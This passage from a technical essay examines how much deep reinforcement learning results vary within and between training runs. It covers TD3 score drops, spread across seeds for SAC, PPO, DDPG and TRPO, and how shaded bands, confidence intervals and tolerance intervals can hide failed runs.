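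The final scores are some evidence against long slumps. On Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues report a mean of 3,682 ± 83 over ten runs at five million steps. They calculate the ± term as 1.96 standard deviations divided by √10, so the standard deviation between runs was about 134. None of ten numbers can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from their mean, so the worst Hopper run must have scored at least 3,300. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 3,500 on Walker2d (mean 5,078) and 4,300 on Humanoid (mean 5,433).

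So probably none of those 30 runs was at half its normal score when training ended. If the 30% drop rate applied equally to all three tasks, the chance of this would be about 34% if each drop lasted one evaluation, 11% if it lasted two, and only 0.2% if it lasted five.

But the 30% rate may not apply equally to every task and seed. Fujimoto and colleagues report it for TD3 in general, without a separate number for each task. Drops could be concentrated on Ant, where final scores varied so much between runs that this check can't rule out a collapsed one. They could also be concentrated in a few seeds. If three runs out of ten had a low score in every stretch of ten evaluations and the other seven had none, the overall rate would still be 30%. Someone training a single agent would then get either a run that drops repeatedly or one that never does, which is a very different risk from an occasional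 drop in every run.

### Could test noise produce the drops?

A score can halve even when the policy hasn't changed. An unchanged policy might score 5,000 when the robot stays upright and 500 when it falls early. If the robot falls in half of its episodes, the ten-episode averages vary a lot, and evaluation noise alone produces a 23% rate of 50% drops within ten evaluations, not far from the published 30%. If the robot falls in only one episode in five, the rate is about 1%.

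The answer depends on how consistent TD3's policies are from one episode to the next. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) measured how far the worst of the ten test episodes in the last evaluation, at the end of training, was below the norm, as a percentage. For ordinary TD3, this gap was typically small. A policy that fell in half of its episodes would have shown a large gap, so noise probably doesn't explain most of the halved scores, at least if policies after five million steps are as consistent as the ones they tested.

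### The 2021 result that TD3 is stable

A second measurement in the same paper seems to contradict the 2023 drop rate. Fujimoto and Gu were studying offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience and never tries out its policy during training. Ordinary TD3 is an online algorithm, which collects new experience as it learns.

Their offline version, TD3+BC, changes how the policy learns. Ordinary TD3 looks for actions that the critic rates highly. TD3+BC adds behaviour cloning, which means imitating the actions in the data, and trains the policy π to maximise

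λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here Q is the critic's estimate, a is the action recorded in state s, and λ balances a high estimate against close imitation. The method also rescales the state measurements to a common range.

To measure stability over time, Fujimoto and Gu calculated the percentage difference for the worst of the last ten evaluations of training. It was large for all the offline algorithms they tested, including TD3+BC and two more complicated methods. Fujimoto and Gu describe this variation as "absent in the online setting", which here means ordinary TD3.

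Fujimoto and Gu doubted that randomness in the offline policies was the cause, since TD3+BC's policy always chooses the same action in a given state. They hypothesized that because an offline policy is never trained on the results of its own actions, it performs badly when those actions lead to states the dataset doesn't cover. Instability is also harder to work around offline. An online user can keep training or go back to an earlier checkpoint, but an offline user is supposed to test the policy only once, so the result can depend on exactly when training stopped.

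In 2023, Fujimoto and colleagues cited the 2021 paper as evidence that performance can shift dramatically between episodes. That was a fair description of its offline results but not of its results for ordinary TD3, the algorithm in the 2023 figure. The two measurements of TD3 differ in several ways:

| | Fujimoto and Gu, 2021 | Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Worst of the last ten evaluations, as a percentage difference | Share of evaluations with a drop of at least x% in the next 1, 5 or 10 |
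| Part of training | Last 50,000 steps | Last million steps |
| Length of training | One million steps; no separate length given for online TD3 | Five million steps |
| Tasks in the paper's online TD3 results | HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | The same three, plus Ant and Humanoid |
| Result for TD3 | No significant variation | About 30% for drops of at least 50% within ten evaluations |

### Can both results be right?

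The difference in measures explains only part of the disagreement. If the 2023 rate had applied in 2021, each run would have had about a 30% chance of a halved score in at least one of its last ten evaluations. The 2021 paper generally used five seeds per task. If it also did so for the online comparison, there were 15 runs across three tasks, and four or five of them should have contained a halved score. The chance of finding none would be 0.7^15, or about 0.5%.

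But averaging could have made the drops look smaller. Fujimoto and Gu don't specify whether they averaged the runs before or after picking the worst evaluation. If they averaged first, one halved run out of five would appear as a 10% drop. If they picked the worst evaluation of each run and then averaged the five, a 30% chance of a 50% drop would contribute about 15% to the average drop. Either figure might look minor in a chart designed to show much larger swings in offline policies.

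Training length is a more interesting explanation. The 2021 measurement probably describes TD3 near one million steps, while the 2023 measurement covers steps four million to five million. Fujimoto and colleagues distinguish sudden changes between episodes from a slower instability, in which an algorithm diverges or collapses after too much training. If TD3 becomes less stable with long training, both results could be correct.

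The published final scores don't settle this. Between one and five million steps, TD3's confidence interval grew relative to the mean on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but shrank on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. These intervals also reflect both lasting differences between runs and temporary drops, so they are at best weak evidence about either.

The choice of tasks may also matter. The 2021 comparison left out Ant, the task where TD3's runs had the largest relative spread in 2023, at both one and five million steps. The simulator also changed, from MuJoCo 1.50 to 2.3.3, but there is no particular reason to think this made TD3 less stable.

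The two findings are probably compatible, but only if we read the 2021 result narrowly, as evidence that TD3 can be steady near the end of a fairly short run on three tasks. It doesn't show that online training is stable in general. The 2023 result is the better guide to long runs, but it's uncertain how well it applies to the one-million-step runs in many papers.

### What public logs could settle

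There doesn't seem to be a published replication of the 2023 drop rate, although public data may make one fairly easy. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) contains logs from about 25,000 training runs, which took 72,000 hours in total and include runs of the original TD3 code. It records the software versions, settings and seed of each experiment, so another researcher can repeat a run and look closely at a collapse.

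Huang and colleagues note that papers generally ignore sudden breaks in learning, either because authors leave them out on purpose or because the breaks are "erased by the averaging process". But Huang's team does not calculate how often TD3's score drops.

Anyone replicating these findings would need to check whether the logs contain test scores, because training returns could give a different drop rate. The original TD3 code trains for one million steps by default. Logs of that length could be used to test the 2021 finding, but testing the 2023 finding would require new, longer runs. The most useful experiment would train TD3 for five million steps on all five tasks and calculate both measures from the same scores, near one million steps and again near the end.

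It should also measure how long the drops last. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed two suitable measures. Its short-term risk averages the worst changes between neighbouring evaluations in a run, for example the worst 5%. If the score halved at 3.5% of evaluations, recovered by the next one each time, and didn't otherwise change, this average would be a drop of 35%. The long-term measure uses the drawdown, which is how far the current score is below the best so far. Drawdown stays large until the policy recovers, so a plot of it would distinguish seven brief dips from seven long slumps.

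Chan and colleagues applied these measures to TD3 and four other algorithms but reported the results as rankings, which don't show how often a score halves. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the spread across runs of PPO, SAC and two newer algorithms, rather than how often TD3's score drops and recovers within a run. The 30% figure from 2023 is therefore still the main direct estimate for TD3.

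## Do SAC, PPO, DDPG and TRPO show the same gap?

With all four algorithms, a single run can end up far from the algorithm's average across runs. There is much less evidence on whether their scores drop and recover within a run as often as TD3's do, because most experiments measured differences between runs rather than changes within them.

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Haruto Tanaka and Rupam Mahmood trained 100 agents with PPO and 100 with SAC on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On the 21 tasks they used to compare algorithms, the difference between a near-worst and a near-best run averaged 29% of the score range for PPO and 20% for SAC.

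### One hundred runs per task

Eleven of the 59 tasks are MuJoCo tasks such as Hopper and Ant. The other 48 come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same simulator but scores every task from 0 to 1,000. PPO trained for ten million steps per run and SAC for one million.

Tanaka and Mahmood summarise each run by one number, the mean return over all its training episodes. They rank the 100 runs by this number and calculate

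min-max IPR-90 = (P95 − P5) / (M − m)

IPR means inter-percentile range. P95 and P5 are the scores of the runs at the 95th and 5th percentiles, so the numerator is the range of scores across the middle 90% of runs. M and m are the highest and lowest scores for the task. For example, PPO's runs on walker-stand, where a two-legged body must stay upright, scored from about 200 to 900. If those were the two percentiles, the IPR-90 would be 70%.

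Cutting off 5% at each end prevents one extreme run from determining the result but still counts ordinary bad runs. The MuJoCo tasks have no simple maximum score, so Tanaka and Mahmood use the lowest and highest returns from their own experiments as limits. On those tasks, an IPR-90 from another paper is comparable only if it uses the same limits.

They also tested TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The table gives the average IPR-90 over 21 Control Suite tasks, both for whole runs and for the last 100,000 steps.

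| Algorithm | Steps per run | IPR-90, whole run | IPR-90, last 100,000 steps | Tasks (of 48) where even the 95th-percentile run scored under 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 33% | 26 |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% | 25% | 24 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% | 11% | 17 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% | 17% | 19 |

The averages leave out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored under 200. When every run fails, the scores are similar, and a low IPR-90 would wrongly suggest reliability. The exact rule for selecting tasks makes little difference. If each algorithm is judged on the tasks where its own 95th-percentile run passed 200, the averages are 28%, 19%, 13% and 18%.

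For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained image-recognition networks 100 times each, and the largest IPR-90 they found was 5%. Even TD-MPC, the most consistent of the four, has more than twice that spread. The spread is also wide outside robot control. On five Atari games, IPR-90 averaged 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. But Rainbow's near-worst runs generally beat DQN's near-best ones, so a wide spread doesn't always put a ranking in doubt.

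IPR-90 barely reflects drops within a run. If every run dipped as often as TD3's do, all the means would fall by about the same small amount, and the distance between the percentiles would hardly change.

The figures for the last 100,000 steps are closer to a final score. For both PPO and SAC, the spread between runs is wider over these steps than over the whole run, so the runs don't simply learn at different speeds and then reach the same level. Part of the increase could still come from instability. PPO collected 8,192 steps before each round of updates, so the last 100,000 steps cover only about 12 versions of the policy, and averaging over 12 policies removes less temporary variation than averaging over the whole run.

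### A mean that no run follows

PPO's results on pendulum-swingup are the clearest case of a misleading average. The agent has to swing a pendulum up and keep it upright. About 30% of the 100 runs failed and scored close to zero, while the rest learned the task. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that no individual run followed the mean curve.

Suppose that 70% of runs succeed and level off at 800, while the rest fail and stay at 0. The mean then levels off at 0.7 × 800 = 560. No individual run levels off near 560, though a reader would naturally take the mean curve to show an agent that has half-learned the task.

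The curve also depends heavily on which seeds the experimenter uses. With five seeds, there is a 17% chance (0.7^5) that no run fails and the curve reaches 800, and a 16% chance that three or more fail and the curve stays at 320 or below. Two laboratories with the same code could therefore publish opposite conclusions, and "PPO solves this task" would be about as likely as "PPO mostly fails".

In this example the IPR-90 is 80%, because the 5th-percentile run fails and the 95th-percentile run succeeds. It would also be 80% if 10% or 90% of runs failed. So IPR-90 shows that some runs fail but not how many, and a reader also needs the median or the individual results.

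Pendulum-swingup is an extreme case, but lopsided results are common. Tanaka and Mahmood ran a standard test of normality on the 100 scores for each combination of algorithm and task. The scores departed significantly from a normal distribution in about two thirds of the combinations. Some had a long tail of bad or good runs, and others had two peaks.

### The individual curves are smoothed too

Tanaka and Mahmood plot all 100 runs separately, but each curve is still averaged within its run. They divide each run into 100 equal bins and plot the mean return in each. Binning gives the runs a common time axis, which they need because episodes end at different steps in different runs, but it also removes short drops.

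The amount of smoothing differs between algorithms. One bin covers 100,000 steps (100 Control Suite episodes) of a PPO run, but only 10,000 steps (ten episodes) of a SAC run. If five consecutive episodes in a bin score half the usual return, the plotted point falls by 25% for SAC and 2.5% for PPO. A SAC curve could therefore look rougher than a PPO curve even if both algorithms were equally unstable.

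Because the bins don't overlap, the curves stay more jagged than they would with a moving window of the same width. They are good enough to show which runs succeed, but not to count collapses. Tanaka and Mahmood have published their data, so someone could try to calculate drop rates from the returns before binning. Those are training returns, so the rates would not be directly comparable with TD3's.

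### Changes within a run

The best evidence on within-run instability in SAC comes from an older paper, *Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (Januszewski, Olko et al., 2021), which compared its own algorithm, ED2, with SAC, SUNRISE and SOP. ED2 trains five actors, each with its own pair of critics, and averages the five actors' actions at test time. SUNRISE combines several SAC agents, and SOP is a simplified relative of TD3.

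They trained each algorithm with 30 seeds for three million steps on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Every 10,000 steps they tested the policy on 30 episodes. They then measured three kinds of stability:

- Inference stability is how consistently one policy scores from one test episode to the next. They measured it by the standard deviation of the test returns.
- Asymptotic performance stability is how similar the final scores of different runs are.
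- Training stability is how well a run avoids losing performance as it trains.

In the earlier statistical model, the first corresponds to evaluation noise, the second mostly to between-run variation, and the third mostly to within-run instability. ED2 did best on all three.

On Humanoid at the end of training, ED2's test returns stayed within 1% of their average, while those of the other three algorithms varied by as much as 11%. If 11% is the standard deviation of a single episode, the mean of 30 episodes has a standard deviation of 2%. Noise that small couldn't halve a score, so a large drop late in training in one of these Humanoid curves would almost certainly come from a change in the policy.

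For training stability, Januszewski and colleagues defined the root mean squared deterioration:

RMSD = √[ (1/M) Σ max(R(i−20) − R(i), 0)² ]

R(i) is the mean test return at evaluation i, and M is the number of evaluations. The formula compares each return with the one 20 evaluations (200,000 steps) earlier. It counts any rise as zero and squares any drop, so one large drop counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

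ED2 had the lowest RMSD on all four tasks, which is evidence that SAC's runs drop in score more than they have to. But it doesn't show whether SAC collapses as often as TD3, because RMSD can't distinguish rare collapses from constant jitter. A run that normally scores 5,000 but falls to half that at a random 3.5% of its evaluations has an RMSD of about 460. A run that never collapses, but whose scores vary around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 460, has the same RMSD.

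It can also miss drops while an agent is still improving. If a run gains 1,000 points over 200,000 steps and then dips by 800, its score is still above the earlier one, so the formula records no deterioration. Januszewski and colleagues chose the wide spacing to keep evaluation noise from looking like deterioration, but scores 20 evaluations apart are just as noisy as neighbouring ones. Using 30 test episodes does more to prevent that mistake.

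SAC and SUNRISE also used a learning rate ten times higher than ED2 and SOP did, and larger updates could themselves make training less stable, so SOP is a fairer comparison than SAC. When Januszewski and colleagues tested only one of ED2's five actors, without changing how the agent trained, it performed similarly to SOP and was even less stable. Much of ED2's advantage therefore comes from averaging the actors' actions at test time. Unlike averaging scores, which only smooths the graph, this makes the tested agent itself steadier.

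Even this paper about instability smooths its plotted performance curves, "for a more pleasant look and easier visual assessment". It uses an exponential average with a factor of 0.4. Together with averaging over 30 seeds, this reduces jaggedness by a factor of about 11 if 0.4 is the weight on the old value, or about 17 if it is the weight on the new one.

Tanaka and Mahmood's 2026 experiment shows much better how SAC runs differ from each other, but it has no equivalent of RMSD. The 2021 result is therefore still the more direct evidence about deterioration within SAC runs.

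### Would another set of seeds give the same curve?

If runs differ this much, even the average may not be repeatable. Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) by training ten TRPO agents on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds. They split the agents into two groups of five and plotted each group's mean. The two curves were clearly apart, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Someone who saw the curves in a paper would probably think they came from two different algorithms.

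Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) had reported the same split earlier that year in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, along with one for Hopper, where the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). They also plotted two groups of five DDPG runs on each task, and these curves differed too.

The t value of 9 for HalfCheetah is surprisingly large. A t statistic is the difference between two group means divided by its standard error. If ten runs scored 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, putting the five worst in one group and the five best in the other would give the most extreme t, which is only 5. A t of 9 with five scores per group would require the runs to form two tight clusters that the split happened to separate.

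A more likely explanation is that the test used more than one data point per run. Elsewhere in their paper, Islam and colleagues describe t-tests on "sample rollouts", which are individual episodes. Episodes from the same run are not independent evidence about the algorithm, because the same luck in training affects them all. If the test treated them as independent, it made the difference look far more certain than it was. The experiment is good evidence that two five-run averages can look very different, but the p-value deserves little weight, and one split can't show how often this happens.

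In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) checked whether 20 seeds would be enough for DDPG. They trained 40 agents on HalfCheetah and 40 on a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions. For each task, they drew two sets of 20 runs, tested whether the sets differed, and repeated this 1,000 times. They used two statistical tests and two ways of scoring a run, giving eight results across the two tasks. In seven of these, none of the 1,000 comparisons was significant, and in the eighth, 5.1% were.

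A correctly calibrated test at the 5% level should find a difference between two independent sets of runs from the same algorithm about 5% of the time, whether each set has five runs or 20. Significant differences nearly disappear with 20 seeds, but results of 0% suggest that the sets weren't independent. If Colas and colleagues drew each set separately from the same 40 runs, the two sets shared ten runs on average. This overlap pulls their means together and lowers the expected rate of significant differences to about 0.5%.

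More seeds reduce the gap. DDPG's reported final score on HalfCheetah averaged 3,596, with a standard deviation of 1,102 between runs. The difference between two independent means of five runs therefore has a standard deviation of 1,102 × √(2/5) ≈ 697, or 19% of the average score. For two means of 20 runs, it falls to 348, or 10%, but a difference of that size could still decide which of two similar algorithms looks better.

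For the 2026 data, Tanaka and Mahmood report average standard deviations of 11.2% of the score range for PPO and 6.6% for SAC. By the same calculation, two five-run averages would typically differ by about 71 points out of 1,000 for PPO and 41 for SAC. With 20 runs each, the differences would be about 35 and 21.

### Is DDPG less stable than PPO and TRPO?

The 2017 experiments also directly compare DDPG, TRPO and PPO. Henderson and colleagues ran each algorithm five times per task and calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the results to estimate how much their mean could vary. The table gives the means and intervals. In Swimmer, one of the tasks, a jointed body has to propel itself through a fluid.

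| Task | DDPG | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 214 (141 to 287) | 107 (101 to 118) |

Stability seems to depend on the combination of algorithm and task, so a general ranking of algorithms could easily mislead. Henderson and colleagues concluded that TRPO and PPO were the most stable. This is clearly true on Hopper, where DDPG's interval is wider than its mean, while the width of TRPO's interval is only 7% of its mean. But on HalfCheetah, the width of PPO's interval is 74% of its mean, compared with 58% for DDPG, and on Swimmer the figure for TRPO is 68%.

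Five runs are also too few to reveal occasional failures. A bootstrap can only resample the results it has, and on a task like pendulum-swingup, one in six sets of five runs would contain no failed run. Tanaka and Mahmood found a wide spread for PPO with 100 runs per task, which is a reason to be cautious about PPO's narrow intervals from 2017.

There is also some indirect evidence about instability within DDPG runs. Colas and colleagues scored each HalfCheetah run both by the average of its last ten policies and by a test of the best policy found at any time during training. Averaged over runs, the scores were 3,596 and 3,943, so the last ten policies scored about 9% below the best one. This gap is fairly small, but two summary scores can't show how often a run's performance dipped during training.

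They attributed the close match between the two scores to the steady rise of the learning curves on HalfCheetah. But those curves are averages over 20 runs, so they can't show that the individual runs rise steadily. The high correlation between the two scores across runs is better evidence. On Mountain Car, they plotted 20 DDPG runs individually. Most never found the goal, and those that did were unstable afterwards.

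### Runs that never learn

DDPG fails in a different way when it learns from images instead of measurements of the robot's joints. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) ran DrQ-v2, a DDPG-type agent, with 40 seeds on each of five Control Suite tasks. They chose the five tasks on which earlier results had varied most, so their results show how large the variation can get rather than how large it typically is.

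On the walker task, the mean final score was 769 and the standard deviation was 350. Most of the variation was between runs and came from a few that never learned to walk. If one run in five scored 0 and the others scored 960, the mean would be 768 and the standard deviation 384, close to the real figures. Most runs that hadn't improved in the first 500 episodes didn't improve in the next 500 either.

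To test whether an unlucky start causes poor runs, Bjorck and colleagues trained pairs of agents that shared their initial network weights and first experience but otherwise used different random numbers. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so a bad start did not mean a run would do badly.

They traced the failures to the last step of the actor network, which squeezes each motor command into the range from −1 to 1. If the network's raw output becomes very large, the command sits at one end of this range and small changes to the weights hardly affect it, so the actor gets almost no training signal. This happened early in many runs. Most of them recovered, but the failed runs stayed stuck.

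Rescaling the actor's internal signals to a fixed size before the last layer cut the standard deviation on the walker task from 350 to 8 and raised the mean to 957. A combination of three changes lowered the average standard deviation over the five tasks from 181 to 82 and raised the average score from 405 to 594. So at least some of the variation between runs can be fixed. When Tanaka and Mahmood applied similar rescaling to PPO and SAC in the 2026 experiments, it generally narrowed the spread or raised scores for PPO, but SAC's spread mostly stayed the same or grew, which suggests that the fix doesn't work for every algorithm.

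Bjorck and colleagues also checked how much of the variation was evaluation noise, using ten runs with ten test episodes each. The last column below shows the share of variance in a ten-episode score that comes from this noise, calculated from their figures.

| Task | Variance of a single episode | Variance between runs | Noise share, ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,922 | 80,003 | 0.2% |
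| Hopper | 451 | 9,774 | 0.5% |
| Acrobot | 11,183 | 5,711 | 16% |
| Finger turn | 143,763 | 55,216 | 21% |
| Reacher | 176,212 | 35,232 | 33% |

On three of the five tasks, noise in a single episode's score has a larger variance than the differences between runs. When ten episodes are averaged, the remaining episode noise has the smaller variance on every task. Even on Reacher, averaging 100 episodes instead of ten would reduce the standard deviation of a run's score by only 16%. However, the variance between runs may include temporary dips, as in the grid-world experiment described earlier.

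Noise has a larger effect on how a single-run curve looks. On Reacher, noise alone gives a ten-episode score a standard deviation of about 133, so two evaluations of an unchanged policy would typically differ by 188 points on a scale of 1,000. On the walker task they would differ by about 20. A Reacher curve could therefore be jagged mostly because of noise, but swings of that size on the walker task would have to come from real changes in the policy.

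### The evidence by algorithm

None of these studies reports a drop rate like the one for TD3. The table separates their between-run measurements from their within-run measurements.

| Algorithm | Between-run variation | Within-run instability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | IPR-90 of 29% on average over 21 tasks (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) | Not measured |
| SAC | IPR-90 of 20% on the same tasks (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) | More deterioration than ED2 on all four tasks (Januszewski and colleagues, 2021); drop rate not measured |
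| TRPO | 95% interval from 7% to 68% as wide as the mean, five runs per task (Henderson and colleagues, 2017) | Not measured |
| DDPG | 95% interval from 58% to 108% as wide as the mean, five runs per task (Henderson and colleagues, 2017) | Last ten policies 9% below the best on HalfCheetah; unstable runs on Mountain Car (Colas and colleagues, 2018); drop rate not measured |
| DDPG from images | Standard deviation of 350 around a mean of 769 on the walker task (Bjorck and colleagues, 2021) | Not measured |
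| TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 | IPR-90 of 12% and 18% on the same tasks as PPO (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) | Not measured |

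## What does the shaded band leave out, and what would show it?

Most averaged curves have a shaded band. Many of these bands show how precisely the researchers have estimated the mean, rather than where a single run would probably fall, so they get narrower with more runs even if the runs differ as much as ever. A band calculated separately at each evaluation also can't show whether one run stays low throughout or different runs dip in turn.

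### Six bands for the same ten scores

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, used a language model to rewrite parts of reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions that scored best. In October 2026 they published all ten final scores for one of these, a modified DQN that they trained on Mountain Car with ten seeds. Each step costs one point and an episode stops after 200 steps, so a score of −200 means the car never got out of the valley. From worst to best, the scores were:

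−200.0, −200.0, −153.9, −141.2, −134.7, −128.8, −124.8, −124.4, −120.7, −120.6

Eight runs learned the task and two failed. The mean, x̄, is −144.9, and the standard deviation is

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ] = 30.8

where n is the number of runs. The table shows six bands that a researcher could draw from these scores. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores. A quarter of ten is 2.5, which the usual software rounds down, so here it drops the two worst and two best runs and averages the other six.

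| Band | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | x̄ ± s | −176 to −114 |
| Half a standard deviation | x̄ ± s/2 | −160 to −130 |
| Standard error | x̄ ± s/√n | −155 to −135 |
| 95% confidence interval of the mean | x̄ ± t × s/√n, with t = 2.26 for ten runs | −167 to −123 |
| 95% bootstrap interval of the IQM | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the IQMs of many resampled sets | about −167 to −124 |
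| Minimum to maximum | worst score to best score | −200 to −121 |

The widest band is four times as wide as the narrowest. The standard error band contains only two of the ten scores, and only the range from minimum to maximum includes the two failed runs.

For the bootstrap interval, each resampled set contains ten scores drawn at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed.

The standard deviation can be calculated with a divisor of n or n − 1. Li and colleagues use n and report 29.2. The choice hardly matters for ten runs, but for three runs, using n − 1 gives a value 22% larger.

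Well-known papers define the shaded band differently. The 2018 TD3 paper shades half a standard deviation on each side of the mean, which covers about 38% of runs if they follow a normal distribution. The original SAC paper shades the range from the worst to the best of five runs. For normally distributed runs, that range is on average 2.3 standard deviations wide, while the TD3 band is one standard deviation wide. Two equally variable algorithms would therefore have bands of very different widths in the two papers.

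### Why the standard deviation band misses failures

The standard deviation band for Mountain Car stops at −176, well short of the failed runs, and extends to −114, which is better than any run achieved. This happens whenever the runs form two tight groups and the failures are in the minority. Suppose a share f of the runs scores 0 and the rest score 1. The mean is 1 − f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The lower edge of the band reaches 0 only if

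1 − f ≤ √(f(1 − f)), which simplifies to f ≥ 1/2

If fewer than half of the runs fail, the band contains none of the failures and its upper edge lies above every successful run. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that about 30% of PPO runs failed on the pendulum task. The standard deviation band excluded all of them.

This type of band is still in use. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes reward functions automatically, plots a smoothed mean plus or minus one standard deviation, over ten seeds on most tasks. On one maze task, eight of the ten PPO runs completed 85% to 92% of their last 1,000 training episodes, and the other two completed 11% to 12%. The mean of such rates is about 73%, and a band of one standard deviation either side would run from about 41% to 106%. It would exclude both weak runs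 and include impossible rates above 100%. The paper describes the two weak runs in its text, but a reader couldn't identify them from such a band.

### Why more runs shrink some bands

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs halves it. Suppose Li and colleagues trained 1,000 agents and a fifth of them still failed. The standard error would fall from 9.7 to about 0.9 and the 95% confidence interval would shrink to about ±1.8, but the standard deviation would stay near 30 and the next run would still have a one-in-five chance of failing.

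The narrow interval would be correct, because a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean. It is useful for judging whether one algorithm has a higher average than another, but someone who plans to train one agent can't tell from it what score to expect. In some of Tanaka and Mahmood's plots, the standard error band for 100 runs is barely visible although the runs differ widely.

The multiplier t in the confidence interval accounts for how roughly a few runs estimate the standard deviation. Patterson and colleagues give its value as 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and close to 1.96 for a thousand. A standard error band leaves this multiplier out. If the scores are normally distributed, the band contains the true mean only about 66% of the time with ten runs and 58% with three.

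A band from the minimum to the maximum has the opposite problem, because it usually gets wider with more runs of the same algorithm. For normally distributed scores, its average width is 2.3 standard deviations for five runs, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred.

### What a few runs miss

Li and colleagues normally use three seeds. Their first three runs of the modified DQN on Mountain Car included two failures and had a mean score of −178.6. Ten seeds gave a mean of −144.9 for the same program. The standard error band for the three runs would have extended from −200 to −157, which excludes the ten-run mean. The 95% confidence interval would have included it, but would have extended from −271 to −87, with its lower end far below the worst possible score.

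If one run in five fails and the others score about −131, three seeds can give four quite different results:

| Failed runs out of three | Probability | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −131 |
| 1 | 38% | −154 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
| 3 | 1% | −200 |

The most likely result, and the most misleading, is that none of the three runs fails. This would happen in about half of all three-seed experiments, and the band would be narrow because the successful runs score alike.

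Li and colleagues deserve credit for publishing every score, but they used ten seeds only on Mountain Car. Adding runs only after a disappointing result tends to raise the reported averages, because researchers leave lucky results at three seeds. On a robot task in the same paper, their modified SAC scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The reported mean of 964.7 is far from all three scores, and more seeds could easily move it far up or down.

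Ten seeds are also too few to estimate precisely how often an algorithm fails. If two of ten runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

In 2023, Patterson and colleagues showed how ten runs can miss the problem entirely. They trained DQN on PuddleWorld, in which an agent must reach a goal without wading through costly puddles. About 5% of runs scored very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these is

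0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

In an example from Patterson and colleagues, all ten runs had gone well. Their mean was far above the true average, which came from 250 runs, and four different confidence intervals failed to contain that average. A Bernstein interval, which assumes very little about how the scores are distributed, did contain it, but was so wide that it covered most of the possible range. With this method, they needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm, compared with 30 for a bootstrap interval.

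They found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example, and 30 for an accurate mean. That seems optimistic as a general rule. A set of 20 runs will include no failures 36% of the time, and a set of 30 will include none 21% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Identical bands with opposite stability

Even with unlimited runs, a band can't show how stable each run is. Imagine two experiments with ten runs each:

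- Stuck run: nine runs score 5,000 at every evaluation and the tenth scores 1,000 at every evaluation.
- Rotating dips: every run normally scores 5,000 but falls to 1,000 at one evaluation in ten. The runs take turns, so exactly one is down at any time.

At every evaluation, both experiments produce nine scores of 5,000 and one of 1,000. Both have a mean of 4,600, a standard deviation of 1,265 and a standard error of 400. Their confidence intervals, interquartile means and ranges are also identical, so the two graphs would look the same. The band at each evaluation depends only on the ten scores there, not on which run produced each one. Shuffling the scores among the runs at every evaluation would not change the graph.

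The difference matters to anyone who wants to use one of these agents. If one run in ten gets stuck, training another agent will probably solve the problem. If every run dips from time to time, a new agent will dip too, but a checkpoint from just before or after a dip will work well.

Smoothing can make the band even more misleading. If the researcher first averages each run over ten evaluations, every run with rotating dips becomes a flat line at 4,600. The standard deviation between runs is zero and the band disappears, although every run loses 80% of its score at regular intervals. The experiment with the stuck run keeps its wide band. If the researcher instead calculates the standard deviation at each evaluation and then smooths the band, both experiments keep a standard deviation of 1,265. Readers can't tell from a caption such as "smoothed mean ± one standard deviation", as in the paper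 by Triantafyllidis and colleagues, which order the researchers used.

### Tolerance intervals

Patterson and colleagues recommend measuring spread with a tolerance interval, which estimates where most runs fall from the limited sample observed. An (α, β) tolerance interval should contain at least a share β of all the runs the algorithm could produce, with confidence 1 − α. To calculate it, they take the percentiles that enclose the middle share β of the observed scores, then widen that range by an amount that depends on the number of runs. With more runs, the ends of the interval approach the true percentiles, so its width doesn't shrink to zero.

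This takes many runs if the method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The widest interval it can produce from n runs extends from the worst to the best. The confidence that this range contains at least a share β of all possible runs is

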